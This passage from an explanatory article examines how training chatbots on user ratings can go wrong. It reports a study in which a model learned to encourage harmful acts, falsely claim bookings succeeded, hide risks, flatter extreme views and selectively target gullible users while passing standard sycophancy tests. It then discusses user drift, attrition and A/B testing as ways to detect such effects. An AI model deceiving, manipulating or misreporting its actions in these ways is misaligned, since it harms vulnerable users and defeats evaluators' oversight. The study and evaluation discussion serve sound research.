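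The share of worrying conversations in the rated data rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. That was shortly after the release of two new Claude models, but the rise took several months, and Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to any single cause. The share may have risen because better models gave users fewer errors to complain about. Suppose 1,000 ratings include 600 complaints about errors and 40 worrying conversations. If the complaints halve, the same 40 conversations rise from 4.0% to 5.7% of the ratings.

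### Simulated users who could be swayed

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a developer trains repeatedly on ratings that users can be talked into giving. They began with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already received safety training. Each round had four steps:

1. The current policy talked with simulated users.
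2. Another language model, playing the user, rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. The policy trained on both sets with a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings:

| Setting | What the policy learned |
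|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | To encourage drug use, violence or theft when users wanted approval |
| Booking help, with a booking tool that always failed | To claim success or steer users away from booking |
| Advice about a risky action | To leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead |
| Political questions | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only some users reward harmful encouragement. The prompts described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the policy learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

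The policy could learn to target gullible users from a trait unrelated to gullibility. In a test with equal numbers of gullible and other users, it learned to target people who liked red when that was the only clue. When both groups opened with identical messages, it had to tell them apart during the conversation and made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gullible users and 20% of those with other users.

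A policy can target people more precisely when it has better clues about who they are. If harmful encouragement gains as much reward with a user in one group as it loses with any other user, it increases expected reward only when the user is more likely than not to be in that group. If the group is 2% of users, a clue must be more than 49 times as common among them as among everyone else. A description such as "gullible" could be distinctive enough, but a vague hint probably would not be.

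Common defences worked poorly. Safety examples had little effect in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from training often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and began discouraging people from booking. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, probably because their prompts lacked the clues that triggered the behaviour. A random audit of about 150 real conversations would include those clues and would probably catch behaviour that occurs in 2% of conversations.

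No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the setup were unrealistic, such as the tool that always failed. The study shows that the behaviour can emerge, but not how often it would in a real product. Sharma and colleagues' finding that people often approve of potentially harmful conversations makes the premise more credible but does not show how many users could be swayed.

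### Users who adapt or leave

The simulated users kept the same habits throughout training, but real users change. OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. This could be exogenous drift if people would have started asking such questions anyway, or endogenous drift if a more sympathetic model encouraged them. Either way, a reward signal that worked well for the earlier mix of questions may work badly for the new one.

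An update can look better than it is when dissatisfied users leave. Suppose half of 1,000 users like a flattering assistant and approve of 90% of its answers, while the other half approve of 50%. Overall approval is 70%. If 200 of the dissatisfied users leave, approval among the rest rises to 75%, although nobody likes the assistant any better. The company also loses those users' labels, which were the most likely to correct the problem.

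Users who stay may come to judge the same answer differently. A programmer who comes to trust Tab may check its suggestions less before accepting them, and someone used to praise may come to expect it. Users' interests can change in a similar way in the recommender models described earlier. This would be concept shift, and it could not be told apart from a real improvement using new ratings alone.

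### What randomized comparisons and held-back traffic can detect

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the old or the new version over the same period. Outside events affect both groups, so any difference beyond chance must come from the update. Han and colleagues' test shows how much data this can take when feedback is rare. With a million prompts per version, they would expect about 1,000 hearts for the baseline, 1,097 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. They calculate a 95% interval of 0.7% to 19% for the smaller gain and 19% to 37% for the larger. However, they randomised users but treated every prompt as independent, so a few people who send many hearts could make these intervals too narrow. This leaves the smaller gain uncertain, though the larger one is convincing.

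An A/B test can also reveal side effects, such as the extra farewells, but only if someone measures them. A larger sample would not have solved OpenAI's problem, because its test lacked a good measure of sycophancy. Harm to a minority can even look like success. If an update manipulates 2% of users and raises their approval from 50% to 90%, overall approval rises by 0.8 percentage points.

Short tests also miss effects that build up over several versions. Nie and colleagues describe how Meta produced 15 versions of its character model between January 2024 and April 2025, eight of them after launch. If each of eight updates made users 0.5% more dependent on an assistant, a test of each update might detect nothing, but the total increase would be about 4%.

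A company can look for such effects by keeping a random group of users on an unchanged model for months. It should compare everyone assigned to each group, including those who leave, so that departures count as a result and do not distort the ratings. A third group could receive every improvement except training on user feedback, which would separate the effect of that training from the effect of the other improvements. The company could then give all the groups the same model for a while to see whether the users themselves had changed, as in the test suggested earlier for recommenders.

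Users kept on an old model miss improvements, and some may switch to another product, which weakens the comparison. The company also has to keep that model running and may still need to fix serious safety faults in it. The OpenAI and Cursor accounts don't mention keeping any group on an old model for months.

Such a group could help test the assumption that training a model to earn more hearts makes users stay. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. A 10-percentage-point higher ratio of hearts went with 8% higher odds of staying. But people who already like a chatbot may both send hearts and return, so the correlation does not show that the training causes them to stay. A comparison lasting several months could measure this directly.
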